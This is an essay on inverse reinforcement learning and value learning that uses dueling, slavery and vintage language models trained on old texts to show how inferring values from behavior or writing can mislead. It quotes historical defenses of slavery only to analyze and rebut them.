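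A second record of behavior can remove most of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that if two people have the same reward function but discount the future differently, or live in environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, their policies together determine the reward function up to a constant. The comparison of the two towns is a simple version of this and also assumes that both groups want the same things.

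Adding a constant, such as 100, to every reward changes no choice, so the constant can't be inferred from conduct. It has some moral importance, because without it we can't tell whether a person is choosing between two good lives or two wretched ones. If a mill family's choices were our only evidence, we couldn't tell that the family was miserable.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) finds that a learner free to choose the environments in which it observes behavior would need only a few, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A learner studying historical conduct seldom has that freedom, since one in 1800 could not have moved gentlemen from one society to another to see what they did.

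Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends them to much more general kinds of states and actions, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that the values of states can still be reassigned however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) picks out a single reward function by adding a normalizing convention, such as setting the reward for refusing to zero. Such conventions make results easier to compare, but we can't use them to find out whether men dreaded duels.

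*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidate reward functions by assuming that the true one has a simple structure. That is sensible in many engineering problems, but a general preference for few motives would fail on the duelists. The men in the example have two opposing motives, while the simplest explanations of the strict town's 1.39 involve only one, either a liking for duels or a fear of ostracism.

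*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies people whose rewards depend on what others do. This suits dueling well, because other people inflict the disgrace. The paper finds that a reward function can be impossible to recover exactly when the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies. It therefore aims for a reward function that correctly predicts how one player would respond to the other. For dueling, such a function would predict what gentlemen would do if their neighbors began to forgive refusals, which is most of what a reformer would want to know. But the learner would presumably need to have seen the neighbors behave in more than one way.

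### The same conduct with opposite motives

All of these results assume that people are trying, more or less successfully, to get what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They divided an explanation of conduct into a reward function and a "planner". The planner turns what a person wants into a policy, and it includes the person's skill, biases and poor judgment. The learner sees only the policy and must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

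Any reward function will fit if the learner may choose the planner freely. Imagine a planner that ignores wishes altogether and always produces the observed conduct. Combined with a love of dueling or a hatred of it, this planner makes the same predictions. Even if the learner insists on simple explanations, several remain for the men of the two towns:

| What the men want | How they act on it |
|---|---|
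| To avoid duels and, even more, to avoid disgrace | Fairly sensibly |
| To fight duels and, even more, to suffer disgrace | They tend to choose whatever serves their wishes worst |
| Nothing | They follow fixed habits |
| To do whatever they happen to be doing | Sensibly |

The most troublesome explanation is that the men are perverse and long for disgrace. Changing β from 1 to −1 in the Boltzmann formula describes such men. Dueling is then worth +2.20 and avoiding ostracism −3.58, yet the formula still predicts 80 acceptances in the strict town and 10 in the tolerant one. Comparing the two towns separated a liking for duels from a fear of ostracism, but even comparing a thousand towns would not rule out men who want the opposite of what they pursue.

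When many theories fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the conduct, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the conduct itself. The explanation from fixed habits is little more than that program, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person is probably longer because it must add a great deal, such as how far vanity, fear and false beliefs distort each decision. Reversing both the wishes and the planner requires only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's real wishes from their exact opposite.

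Parts of this argument are less rigorous than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a strange language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, partly on the grounds that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. The point about minus signs is much firmer, and it is enough to make inferring values from behavior difficult.

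*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, argues that the choice between theories of preference matters even if theories with identical predictions are equally useful in science, because a machine acts on the preferences it infers. If it infers that the men dread duels, it will try to keep them out of fights, but if it infers that they love duels and are bad at getting what they love, it will find them opponents.

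Nobody believes that the men long for disgrace, because people assume that others mostly pursue what they want. A designer can build in the same assumption by requiring β to be positive, which is simple and uncontroversial. Cases in which people disagree about what counts as a mistake are harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1804 many Southern gentlemen would have called it foolish to refuse a duel, while a Quaker would have said the same of accepting one. The learner needs somebody's judgment on this before it can infer whether the 80 acceptances express the men's values or a failure to live up to them.

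### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Designers who agree on what counts as a mistake may still build a model of human choice that is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) compared how much error the common models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy for people who choose by some other rule, as long as they take the best action more often than any other. An error in β alone does even less harm. In the example of the two towns, doubling β halves both the −2.20 and the 3.58 but leaves their signs unchanged.

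The condition that people usually take the best action is a substantial assumption. If most challenged men accept in a panic when they would be better off refusing by their own standards, the Boltzmann model wrongly infers that they prefer to accept.

None of the standard models tolerated an error about the discount factor or the consequences of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even small errors of this kind can do serious damage, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. The slightest error about the discount factor or the consequences can put the learned reward function about 0.5 from the true one, so the two are almost unrelated. Tiny discrepancies in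 the observed conduct can have similar effects, and some discrepancy is unavoidable because nobody can observe a policy exactly.

An invented example shows how such a small error can matter so much. A reward function gives a man a reward of 9,000 for entering a certain state and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. If γ is 0.90, the penalty is discounted to 9,000 when he decides whether to enter, so it cancels the reward. The function then predicts the same conduct as an ordinary one without this reward and penalty. If γ is really 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 9,100, and the difference of 100 outweighs motives with values like 1.39 or −2.20. A learner that assumes 0.90 cannot tell the two functions apart, although they would lead a man whose γ is 0.91 to behave quite differently.

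This is a worst case. A sensible designer would rule out reward functions with enormous terms that happen to cancel, and Skalse and Abate say that such restrictions might avoid some of the trouble, provided they don't also exclude the true reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also cite encouraging tests by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors but better models led to smaller ones.

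A learner could easily have made such errors in the historical cases. To infer a duelist's motives, it would have had to guess how likely he thought he was to die and how much he cared what his reputation would be in ten years.

### Allowing for ignorance and weakness of will

One way to improve the model is to build in particular human failings. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 with false beliefs and temptation. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A standard learner would infer that the person prefers donuts, while theirs could infer that the person preferred the café but gave in to temptation.

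The temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with k set to 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30, each one step after the last. Before buying, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once at the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

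Skalse and Abate proved that IRL generally cannot identify the best policy for people who discount in this way. They also note that "best" is ambiguous here, because the person's ranking of the options changes between the two moments. Before the learner can interpret the data, the designer has to decide whether to count the preference the person had when joining or the one they had when going home, which is a judgment about how to live. Most people would choose the preference at joining, perhaps because plans made calmly and in advance seem wiser.

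These models would have helped a learner interpret the conduct of a man who accepted a challenge while drunk and regretted it in the morning. They would not have suited Hamilton, who weighed the dangers calmly beforehand. A learner looking for weakness of will might still have recognized that Hamilton disapproved of dueling, but it would have wrongly predicted that he would refuse if he had time to think.

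Ignorance explains some of the other cases better. The husbands in Riyadh held false beliefs about one another. A learner with a record of those beliefs could have corrected for them, but with only a record of the men's conduct, it might have mistaken the effect of those beliefs for an objection to wives working.

Researchers have continued to add to the list of failings. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behavior by imperfect memory, but it assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works, and its account of memory is probably too simple for real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases that arise from what people attend to when they plan. Hamilton's failing was not one of memory or attention.

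*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a person's policy stays the same over time. This is relevant to Hamilton, whose objection to killing may have developed late. If so, a learner that pooled all his affairs of honor would have averaged his earlier and later attitudes. Still, it can be hard to tell whether a man's behavior changed because his values did or because he was learning how to get what he already wanted.

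*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one answer to the next to allow for bias in the human ratings used to train a chatbot. A learner could treat duelists similarly by setting β near zero whenever a man faced the threat of posting, so that his acceptance would count for almost nothing as evidence. The learner would then not conclude that the strict town liked duels. However, somebody would first have to recognize the threat as a distortion. Many gentlemen would have said that fear of disgrace kept men honorable, and would have wanted the learner to count it.

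### Learning how people err

Designers might prefer to let the learner infer people's errors for itself. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the learner needs at least some initial assumption or outside information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) supplies this information as examples that pair people's conduct with their actual rewards. The learner is trained on how people with known aims behave, including how they go wrong, and can then infer the aims of other people from their conduct.

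For gentlemen around 1800, the examples might have come from card games and business deals, where the aims seem obvious. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason for caution even there, using the example of Alice, who decides to call in a poker game against Bob. She may believe that she has the better hand and want his money. Or she may believe that he has the better hand and want to lose, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego. Her decision fits both aims, though they are opposites. Anyone who labels her conduct "wants to win" is relying on knowledge of how people usually play cards.

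That knowledge is good enough for most purposes. A learner that had it would find that the dueling gentlemen played cards and ran their estates with reasonable skill, and would infer that they were not avoiding disgrace by accident while wanting it. This inference assumes that people pursue honor about as competently as money. But the learner could not tell from skill at cards how to divide the strict town's 1.39 between dueling and ostracism.

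Labeled examples of duels would settle the division, but someone would have to write the labels. Hamilton would have labeled his own acceptance of a challenge as a concession to prejudice. Charles Gibson, who still defended the Southern code after it had vanished, would presumably have labeled many acceptances as a proper concern for honor. A learner trained on either man's labels would have applied his interpretation to everyone.

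### Asking the duelist

Cooperative IRL gives the human a reason to teach the machine, so the machine can ask questions instead of relying on watching. Questions about hypothetical circumstances can also supply the variation that a single society lacks. Suppose a machine asked each of the hundred men in the strict town whether he would accept a challenge if nobody could ever find out that he had refused. If ten said yes, the machine would have the tolerant town's figure without observing that town.

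This repair would probably have worked better on Hamilton than any other, since he wrote down both his objection to dueling and his reason for fighting anyway. It replaces assumptions about conduct with assumptions about speech, namely that the person knows the answer and wants the machine to have it.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post, discusses learning human values well enough to improve on people's own choices. In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that a machine should begin by learning how people want their lives to go. The post's author replied that this assumes people can be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. The author thought this assumption was better than most but could still be wrong. The reader agreed, and admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life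 to go.

Duelists also had reasons to hide the answer. A gentleman who admitted to a machine that he dreaded a duel would have wondered who else might hear of it. Cooperative IRL assumes that the human gains by being understood, but in the strict town a frank man might have lost his reputation. Other men might have wrongly claimed that they would refuse if nobody were watching, since that is easy to say and people like to think that they are above caring about public opinion.

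Even an honest answer from Hamilton might not settle how the machine should help him. He opposed dueling but also cared about his honor, so he might have asked for a way to end the practice and, in the meantime, for help in meeting Burr honorably. A machine that understood both wishes perfectly would still have had to decide whether to help him get to the duel in Weehawken.

The child workers would have gained less from such questions. A machine that asked whoever made the decision would have asked their parents, and many in Lancashire would have told it to leave the age limit alone. Gibson would have sincerely defended dueling to it. In both cases the machine would have learned exactly what they thought, so it would have had no error to correct.

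## Slavery and the people who defended it

Some slaveholders would have told a machine that slavery was wrong, much as Hamilton would have told it that dueling was wrong. Others defended slavery at length, and their opinions matched their conduct. Even a machine that perfectly separated the two would not have learned from these defenders that slavery was wrong. It could have learned that only from people who disagreed with them, above all the people they enslaved.

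### Slaveholders who condemned slavery

In January 1773 Patrick Henry, the Virginia politician later famous for demanding liberty or death, thanked a Quaker named Robert Pleasants for a book against the slave trade. The letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, calls slavery an "Abominable Practice", contrary to the Bible and destructive of liberty. Henry admitted in it that he owned slaves he had bought himself. He wrote that he was "drawn along by ye. general inconvenience of living without them" and could not justify it.

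A record of Henry's purchases would not have revealed his disapproval of slavery, just as a record of duels would not have revealed Hamilton's disapproval of dueling. Henry thought his case was typical. He told Pleasants that every honest man who considered slavery rejected it in theory, but very few did so in practice.

Some evidence supports this. Arthur Lee's *Extract from an Address in the Virginia Gazette of March 19, 1767* urged Virginia's assembly to consider abolition. In 1790 Pleasants himself complained in a newspaper letter, *To the Printer*, that many writers opposed freedom for black people without trying to justify slavery on principle. Pleasants was a campaigner and may have ignored the better arguments against him, but he would hardly have made the same complaint about the South fifty years later.

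Henry had a weaker excuse than Hamilton. Nobody would have publicly called him a coward for freeing his slaves, and he would mainly have lost money. According to Milestone Documents' *Letter to Robert Pleasants, a Quaker, Concerning Slavery*, he knew that he was unwilling to make the financial sacrifice. Virginia law made it hard to free anyone until 1782, but he could have done so after that, and he still owned dozens of people when he died in 1799. Pleasants freed his slaves, and Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in the state, began in 1791 to free about five hundred.

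Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1787), describing the dealings of master and slave as "the most unremitting despotism" on one side and degrading submission on the other. He wrote that children saw this and learned to do the same, "for man is an imitative animal". Yet he continued to set that example by holding slaves himself. He still owned 130 people when he died, according to Theories of Race's *Thomas Jefferson*, and his estate sold them to pay his debts.

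Jefferson's opinions would not have been a safe guide either. In the same book, he asserted that black people were inferior and proposed sending them out of the country once they were freed. A machine that learned from what he said instead of what he did would have supported emancipation followed by mass deportation.

### Aristotle and Calhoun

In *Politics*, Aristotle reports some people's objection that slavery is unjust because slaves and free people differ only by law, not by nature. He answers that in any whole made of parts, one part rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body. He argues that some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul. In his view, they can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves, and physical work is the best they can do. He concludes that these people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master.

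Aristotle conceded that war could enslave people who were not slaves by nature, so his argument did not defend everything the Greeks did. He also admitted that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free people and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul, so he had no reliable way to identify natural slaves. Public Seminar's *What Did Aristotle Think About Slavery* reads him as willing to entertain arguments from all sides without clearly endorsing any. That reading is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that slavery is "both expedient and right" for some people.

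Most of his contemporaries seem to have offered no such theory. According to Philobiblon's *A moral test*, which summarizes the philosopher Bernard Williams, the Greeks generally did not try to justify slavery. They believed their society could not function without it and hoped they would never be enslaved themselves.

On February 6, 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina urged the Senate to refuse antislavery petitions. In the speech, which Teaching American History publishes as *Slavery a Positive Good*, he called Southern slavery "a positive good" and refused to concede, even by implication, that it was an evil. He claimed that Africans had never been so civilized, physically, morally or intellectually, as they had become in the South. He argued that in every wealthy society one class had lived on the labor of another, and that the Southern arrangement was kinder than most. He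 compared an old slave, surrounded by family and friends, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. He also claimed that slavery made Southern politics more stable by sparing the region the conflict between labor and capital.

The poorhouse comparison left out the owner's power to sell the old slave's children. It was also open to an objection Abraham Lincoln made later. He said that although many volumes had been written to prove slavery a good thing, nobody had ever heard of a man who wanted to benefit from it by being a slave himself.

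White Southern opinion had changed since Henry's letter. Teaching American History's introduction to the *Speech on Abolition Petitions* says that the American Founders would not have recognized the "positive good" thesis, but that it came to characterize the opinion of the next generation of Southerners. The enslaved population had grown from about 700,000 in 1790 to more than two million in 1830. The introduction to *Slavery as a Positive Good*, another edition of the speech, explains the new defense partly as a response to abolitionists and to Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, in which enslaved Virginians killed dozens of white people. A machine retrained every ten years on what white Southerners said about slavery would have become more favorable to slavery over this period.

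Suppose an AI system could infer exactly what people want and believe from their behavior. In Patrick Henry, it would find a gap between what he did and what he thought was right, and it could follow his judgment rather than his conduct. In John C. Calhoun, it would find a slaveholder who had heard the objections and thought slavery was good. His defense of slavery served his own interests, which is a reason to distrust it, but there is little sign that he privately believed anything else. He might have changed his mind after fuller reflection, but a system that learned the views he actually held would still learn to endorse slavery.

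### Whose conduct is in the data

Slavery was common in the South, but most Southerners did not own slaves, and a large share of Southerners were themselves enslaved. According to NCpedia, the 1860 census counted 3,953,760 enslaved people in a US population of 31,443,321, or about one in eight. University of Maryland figures show that they were the majority in two states, with 57 percent of the population in South Carolina and 55 percent in Mississippi.

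Slave owners were a minority even among free people. Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* reports that 46 percent of free households in South Carolina and 49 percent in Mississippi owned slaves. If these households were about as large as other free households, their members made up only about a fifth of the people in each state. On that assumption, South Carolina had nearly three enslaved people for every person in a slaveholding family. Slavery was common practice without having general consent, although many free people who owned no slaves supported it, rode in slave patrols or hoped to buy slaves one day.

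A machine trained on plantation ledgers and wills would learn little about these proportions, because slave owners wrote those records. Enslaved people also left some writing of their own. On January 6, 1773, twelve days before Henry wrote to Pleasants, a man who signed himself Felix petitioned the governor of Massachusetts on behalf of the colony's slaves. He complained that they had no property, no wives, no children, no city and no country. *A Slave Writes Thomas Jefferson* (2012) discusses an anonymous letter, signed "A Slave", that Jefferson received as president.

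Documents attributed to slaves needed checking. On the day of Calhoun's speech, according to Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, Representative John Quincy Adams raised in the House a petition that supposedly came from slaves. His opponents moved to censure him before discovering that the petition supported slavery. Someone had presumably forged it to embarrass him.

Running away is harder to fake, but a machine could easily misread it. According to a newspaper of the time in House Divided's *Number of Fugitive Slaves*, census takers recorded people who had run away and not returned within the year. In 1860 they reported 803, or about one enslaved person in 4,900. Under the Boltzmann rule, with β set to 1 as for the duelists, staying in slavery is worth 8.5 more than running away. The equivalent figure for accepting a duel was 1.39. A machine that ignored the penalties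 would conclude that enslaved people were about six times as attached to slavery as gentlemen were to dueling.

Enslaved people who ran away risked whipping, sale and death, and usually had to leave their families. The figure of 803 also omits everyone patrols caught and everyone who hid in the woods for a few weeks and came back. During the Civil War, when the Union army offered a nearer refuge, about half a million people reached its lines, by a common estimate. That is more than 120,000 a year, though enslaved people's wishes had presumably not changed much since 1860. Much like the tolerant town in the earlier dueling example, the war showed what people chose when the penalty was lower.

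Open revolt was rarer still. Historical Statistics of the United States lists major slave revolts and uprisings from 1663 to 1853, and nearly all of them ended in defeat and executions. Revolts were rare at least as much because they were dangerous as because few people wanted them.

Asking enslaved people what they wanted would not have been reliable either, at least while their owners could punish them for the answer. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, describes in his *Narrative* (1845) a man who met his master, Colonel Lloyd, on the road and did not recognize him. Lloyd asked whether the colonel treated him well, and the man said no. A few weeks later the man learned that Lloyd was selling him to a Georgia trader because of this answer. Douglass wrote that because of such cases, slaves almost always told strangers that they were content and their masters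 kind. Narratives by people who had escaped, such as Douglass and Harriet Jacobs, are better evidence because the writers had less to fear, though the abolitionists who helped publish them had a cause to promote.

Some of the acceptance that slaves showed was probably real. In *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), Paul Benson argues that slavery in ancient Greece could not have lasted unless many slaves had partly accepted its norms, because owners had to trust the slaves who cooked for them and raised their children. He doubts that any slave accepted those norms completely. An AI system that learned from these slaves' behavior would need to correct for what they had learned to expect under slavery.

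### Counting everyone's preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell responds to the fear that machines will pick up our vices by watching us. He observes that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. A machine built on his plan would learn the preferences of everyone its actions affect, so in 1800 it would give a field hand's wish to leave the same weight as the planter's wish to keep him.

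In South Carolina in 1860, 57 of every 100 people were enslaved, 20 belonged to slaveholding families and 23 were other free people. If we assign slavery an invented value of 10 for each member of a slaveholding family, 1 for each other free person and −30 for each enslaved person, the total is 200 + 23 − 1,710, or −1,487. A machine designed to maximize this total would therefore end slavery.

The verdict on slavery depends on how strongly people feel as well as how many they are. In the United States as a whole, seven people in eight were free, so a machine that gave everyone one vote might have kept slavery over the objection of every enslaved person. Adding up the strength of people's preferences protects a minority better, but it requires a common scale, which people's behavior doesn't provide. Inverse reinforcement learning measures the strength of a person's preferences relative to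 the randomness in that same person's choices, so it cannot show whether a preference scored 10 for a planter is as strong as one scored 10 for a field hand. Jefferson, a slaveholder, wrote that black people's griefs were transient. A designer who assumes instead that everyone can suffer about equally is probably right, but that assumption doesn't come from anyone's choices.

The problem is more serious if the machine has to learn how much each person counts. If every free person has a weight of 1 and every enslaved person a weight of w, the total for the 100 people is 223 − 1,710w, which is positive whenever w is below about 0.13. South Carolina kept slavery and enforced it with laws and patrols. A machine that assumed the state was pursuing the good of its people would infer that an enslaved person counted for less than about 13 percent as much as a free one, and with those weights it would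 recommend slavery.

Russell does not propose to learn the weights this way. He discusses the utilitarian tradition, in which everyone's preferences count equally, and the designer builds in that rule. The system therefore does not learn the rule that condemns slavery from the conduct of a slaveholding society. Engineers in 1800 could have found the rule among Quakers or in petitions like Felix's, but they would have had to trust those sources over the conduct of nearly every powerful person they knew.

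Calhoun might even have accepted counting everyone's interests equally, since he claimed that slavery was good for both races. Aristotle held that a master and a natural slave share the same interest and are friends, but that the reverse is true where slavery rests on law and force. By that test, the half million enslaved people who left during the Civil War are strong evidence against the American slaveholders' claim.

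A defender of slavery could reply that the fugitives did not know what was good for them. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright attributed running away to a mental disease he named drapetomania. An AI system that used Cartwright's account of human error would have treated the wish to escape as a lapse, like eating a donut on the way to a vegetarian café, and would have helped return the fugitives to slavery.

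### Could slaveholders have known better?

Cartwright's diagnosis suited the slaveholders among whom he practiced, but self-interest may not explain all such views. Philosophers have debated this mostly in connection with ancient Greece. Michael Slote, in *Is Virtue Possible?* (1982), attributed the Greeks' ignorance about slavery partly to their culture and partly to "personal limitations", according to a passage quoted in David Botting's *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions* (2015). Susan Wolf went further and argued that people do not deserve blame for a wrong their culture has left them unable to see.

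Michele Moody-Adams, who named this position the "inability thesis", rejected it in 1994. She argued that a culture cannot by itself make anyone blind, because it lasts only as long as individuals choose to keep it going. Slaveholders profited from slavery and had good reason not to examine it. She calls the result affected ignorance, a choice not to know something important that would be easy to know. Mason and Wilson (2017), in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, compare it to the ignorance of a tabloid editor who demands exclusive gossip and takes care never to ask whether her reporters are hacking phones. On this view the slaveholders' error was self-serving. Moody-Adams allows that we might forgive them, but thinks excusing them entirely would deny their humanity.

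Calhoun fits her account well. He wanted the Senate to turn the petitions away because even "the most unquestionable right may be rendered doubtful" once people agree to debate it. That worry is odd given his claim that the facts supported him, although he also feared, correctly, that the dispute would break up the Union.

Aristotle does not fit this explanation well. Benson points out that he had the same motive to avoid the subject, yet he examined it, noted the objections and still reached the wrong answer. Benson thinks he may have lacked evidence. As an aristocrat, Aristotle never worked beside slaves and probably knew few of them well, and their position gave them little chance to show him how well they could reason. If so, much of his error was factual.

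Eighteenth-century opponents of slavery argued that the supposed inferiority of enslaved people was an effect of their enslavement, as Jorati (2024) recounts in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*. A machine could mistake this effect for a natural trait even with excellent data. For example, where the law forbids teaching slaves to read, accurate records will show that few of them can.

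Tracy Isaacs and Nigel Pleasants (a philosopher, not Henry's Quaker friend) describe an error that is closer to purely moral. As Botting summarizes them, Isaacs thinks people in such cultures often fail to notice that a practice raises any moral issue. She would talk to them first, and blame them only if they then ignored the evidence. Pleasants thinks people seldom question an institution until dissidents attack it, and even then may honestly be unable to see it as the dissidents do. He would treat the dispute as a serious moral disagreement, like those of today. On either view, Virginians have less excuse than Athenians, because Lee had written in their own newspaper, antislavery books were circulating, and Calhoun himself told the Senate that a large part of the North believed slavery was a sin.

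People may be to blame for ignorance they didn't choose. Mason and Wilson argue that ignorance can come from a vice, such as caring too little about the truth, and Freedman, in *Knowing Better*, holds that motivated ignorance can be culpable without being willful. Neil Levy objects that people who don't see their arrogance or laziness as a vice have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct it, so we can't reasonably expect them to. Other philosophers think the question of what people knew is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives their example of an ancient slaveholder who, by beating her slave, shows that she cares too little about the slave's interests, whatever she believes about slavery.

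Blame is separate from wrongness, a distinction that Gideon Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) calls crucial. Even if every Greek slaveholder deserved to be excused, a machine that copied them would still have learned to keep slaves. For its designers, the kind of error matters more than the blame. If Aristotle was wrong about what slaves could do, better information might have corrected him. If Calhoun's beliefs came from his financial interest in slavery, the machine could give less weight to the opinions of people who profit. The two kinds of error are often mixed, and Mason and Wilson doubt that anyone can say whether a belief in racial inferiority is a factual mistake or a moral one.

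Correcting factual errors and removing self-interest would not change the mind of a planter who had the facts right, gained nothing from slavery and still thought that a slave's suffering mattered less than his own. A moral realist would say that there was something this planter did not know. An anti-realist would say that his values differed from ours, or that he was applying his own principles inconsistently. Henry pointed to this kind of inconsistency when he marveled that people so fond of liberty, with so gentle a religion, could keep slaves. His argument was sound, but he kept slaves himself even though he already accepted it when he wrote the letter.

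## What language models trained on old texts reproduce

A machine that learned from writing would have had Patrick Henry's letter against slavery as well as the record of his purchases of enslaved people. It would also have had Calhoun's speech and Douglass's *Narrative*. A language model trained on all of these learns to continue each of them, so it learns both the case for slavery and the case against it.

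### Why predicting text gives no verdict

In pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty, or loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used. Suppose that writers continue a passage in way i with frequency pᵢ and that the model gives this continuation a probability of qᵢ. The average loss is then:

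L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

This loss is smallest when qᵢ equals pᵢ for every continuation, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in its data.

For example, suppose 100 texts contain the words "Slavery is", and 60 continue with "an evil" and 40 with "a blessing". A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85, because it gives such a low probability to what the 40 proslavery texts say. Training would move this second model towards 0.6 and 0.4, although most people today would prefer its original answer. If 99 of the texts had called slavery a blessing and one had called it an evil, the model would learn to give "an evil" a probability of 0.01.

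These proportions change with the context. The phrase "an evil" might have a probability of 0.98 after the masthead of a Quaker newspaper and 0.05 after the words "the Senator from South Carolina". The model therefore contains a different mixture of judgments about slavery for each kind of writer it can recognize, rather than a single judgment that an engineer could look up.

What a user sees also depends on how the software picks words. If it picks them at random, weighted by probability, four users in ten will read that slavery is a blessing. If it always picks the most likely continuation, every user will read that slavery is an evil. In a society where the proportions were reversed, that second setting would make support for slavery look unanimous.

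A verdict can come from later training, when developers reward some answers over others. It might also come from searching for the model's most coherent set of judgments, an approach that belongs with the discussion of reflective equilibrium.

### Models that stop at a date

Several groups have built vintage language models, which are trained on old texts. A modern model told to answer like a Victorian is a poor substitute. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of later events, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the Second World War.

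A vintage model has no knowledge of later events to suppress. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish print from 1800 to 1918 and asked the largest one when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently confusing the EU with a dynastic union.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models, talkie, which was trained on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its training texts stop at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training texts stop just before the First World War. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues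 built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates, and named it after Leopold von Ranke, the historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
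| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. All four models are small by current standards, which limits their ability. Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about historical events from before their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further detail for 34.5 percent of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent. A strange moral answer from one of these models may therefore reflect its limited ability rather than the morals of its period.

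### Whose words the models learn

A model trained on old texts learns most from the groups that left the most surviving text, which were not necessarily the largest groups. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library. Another 0.07 percent comes from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where shorthand writers took down the speech of servants, thieves and shopkeepers. To influence the model much, a person generally had to be able to write, find a publisher, and have a library keep the book until somebody scanned it.

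Göttlich and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Ahmad that power influences which texts a model learns from. Archives survive unevenly, institutions digitize some countries' records before others', and a few languages dominate, so a model can reproduce colonial hierarchies even if its developers add nothing of their own.

Enslaved Americans are an extreme case. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to read, so a model trained on American print would encounter most of them through what other people wrote. When a man ran away, the newspaper printed his owner's advertisement, which might describe his scars and offer a reward but seldom gave his reasons for leaving.

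What people wrote also differs from how they behaved. Clergymen wrote many sermons against dueling, while many duelists wrote nothing about it, so a model could easily overestimate how strongly a challenged man's friends would have opposed dueling. This bias can be useful, because a model trained on what was in print in 1804 would have learned the case against dueling, which a list of duels leaves out.

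Business records show what people did more directly than other writing does, but developers tend to lose them when they clean their data. To get rid of garbled scans, Kocur removed lines in which too few of the words were alphabetic. Those lines contained 52 percent of all the digits in the text, so tables and price lists make up a smaller share of the training data than of the printed originals. A similar filter applied to a plantation ledger might delete the prices of enslaved people but keep the planter's remarks about the weather.

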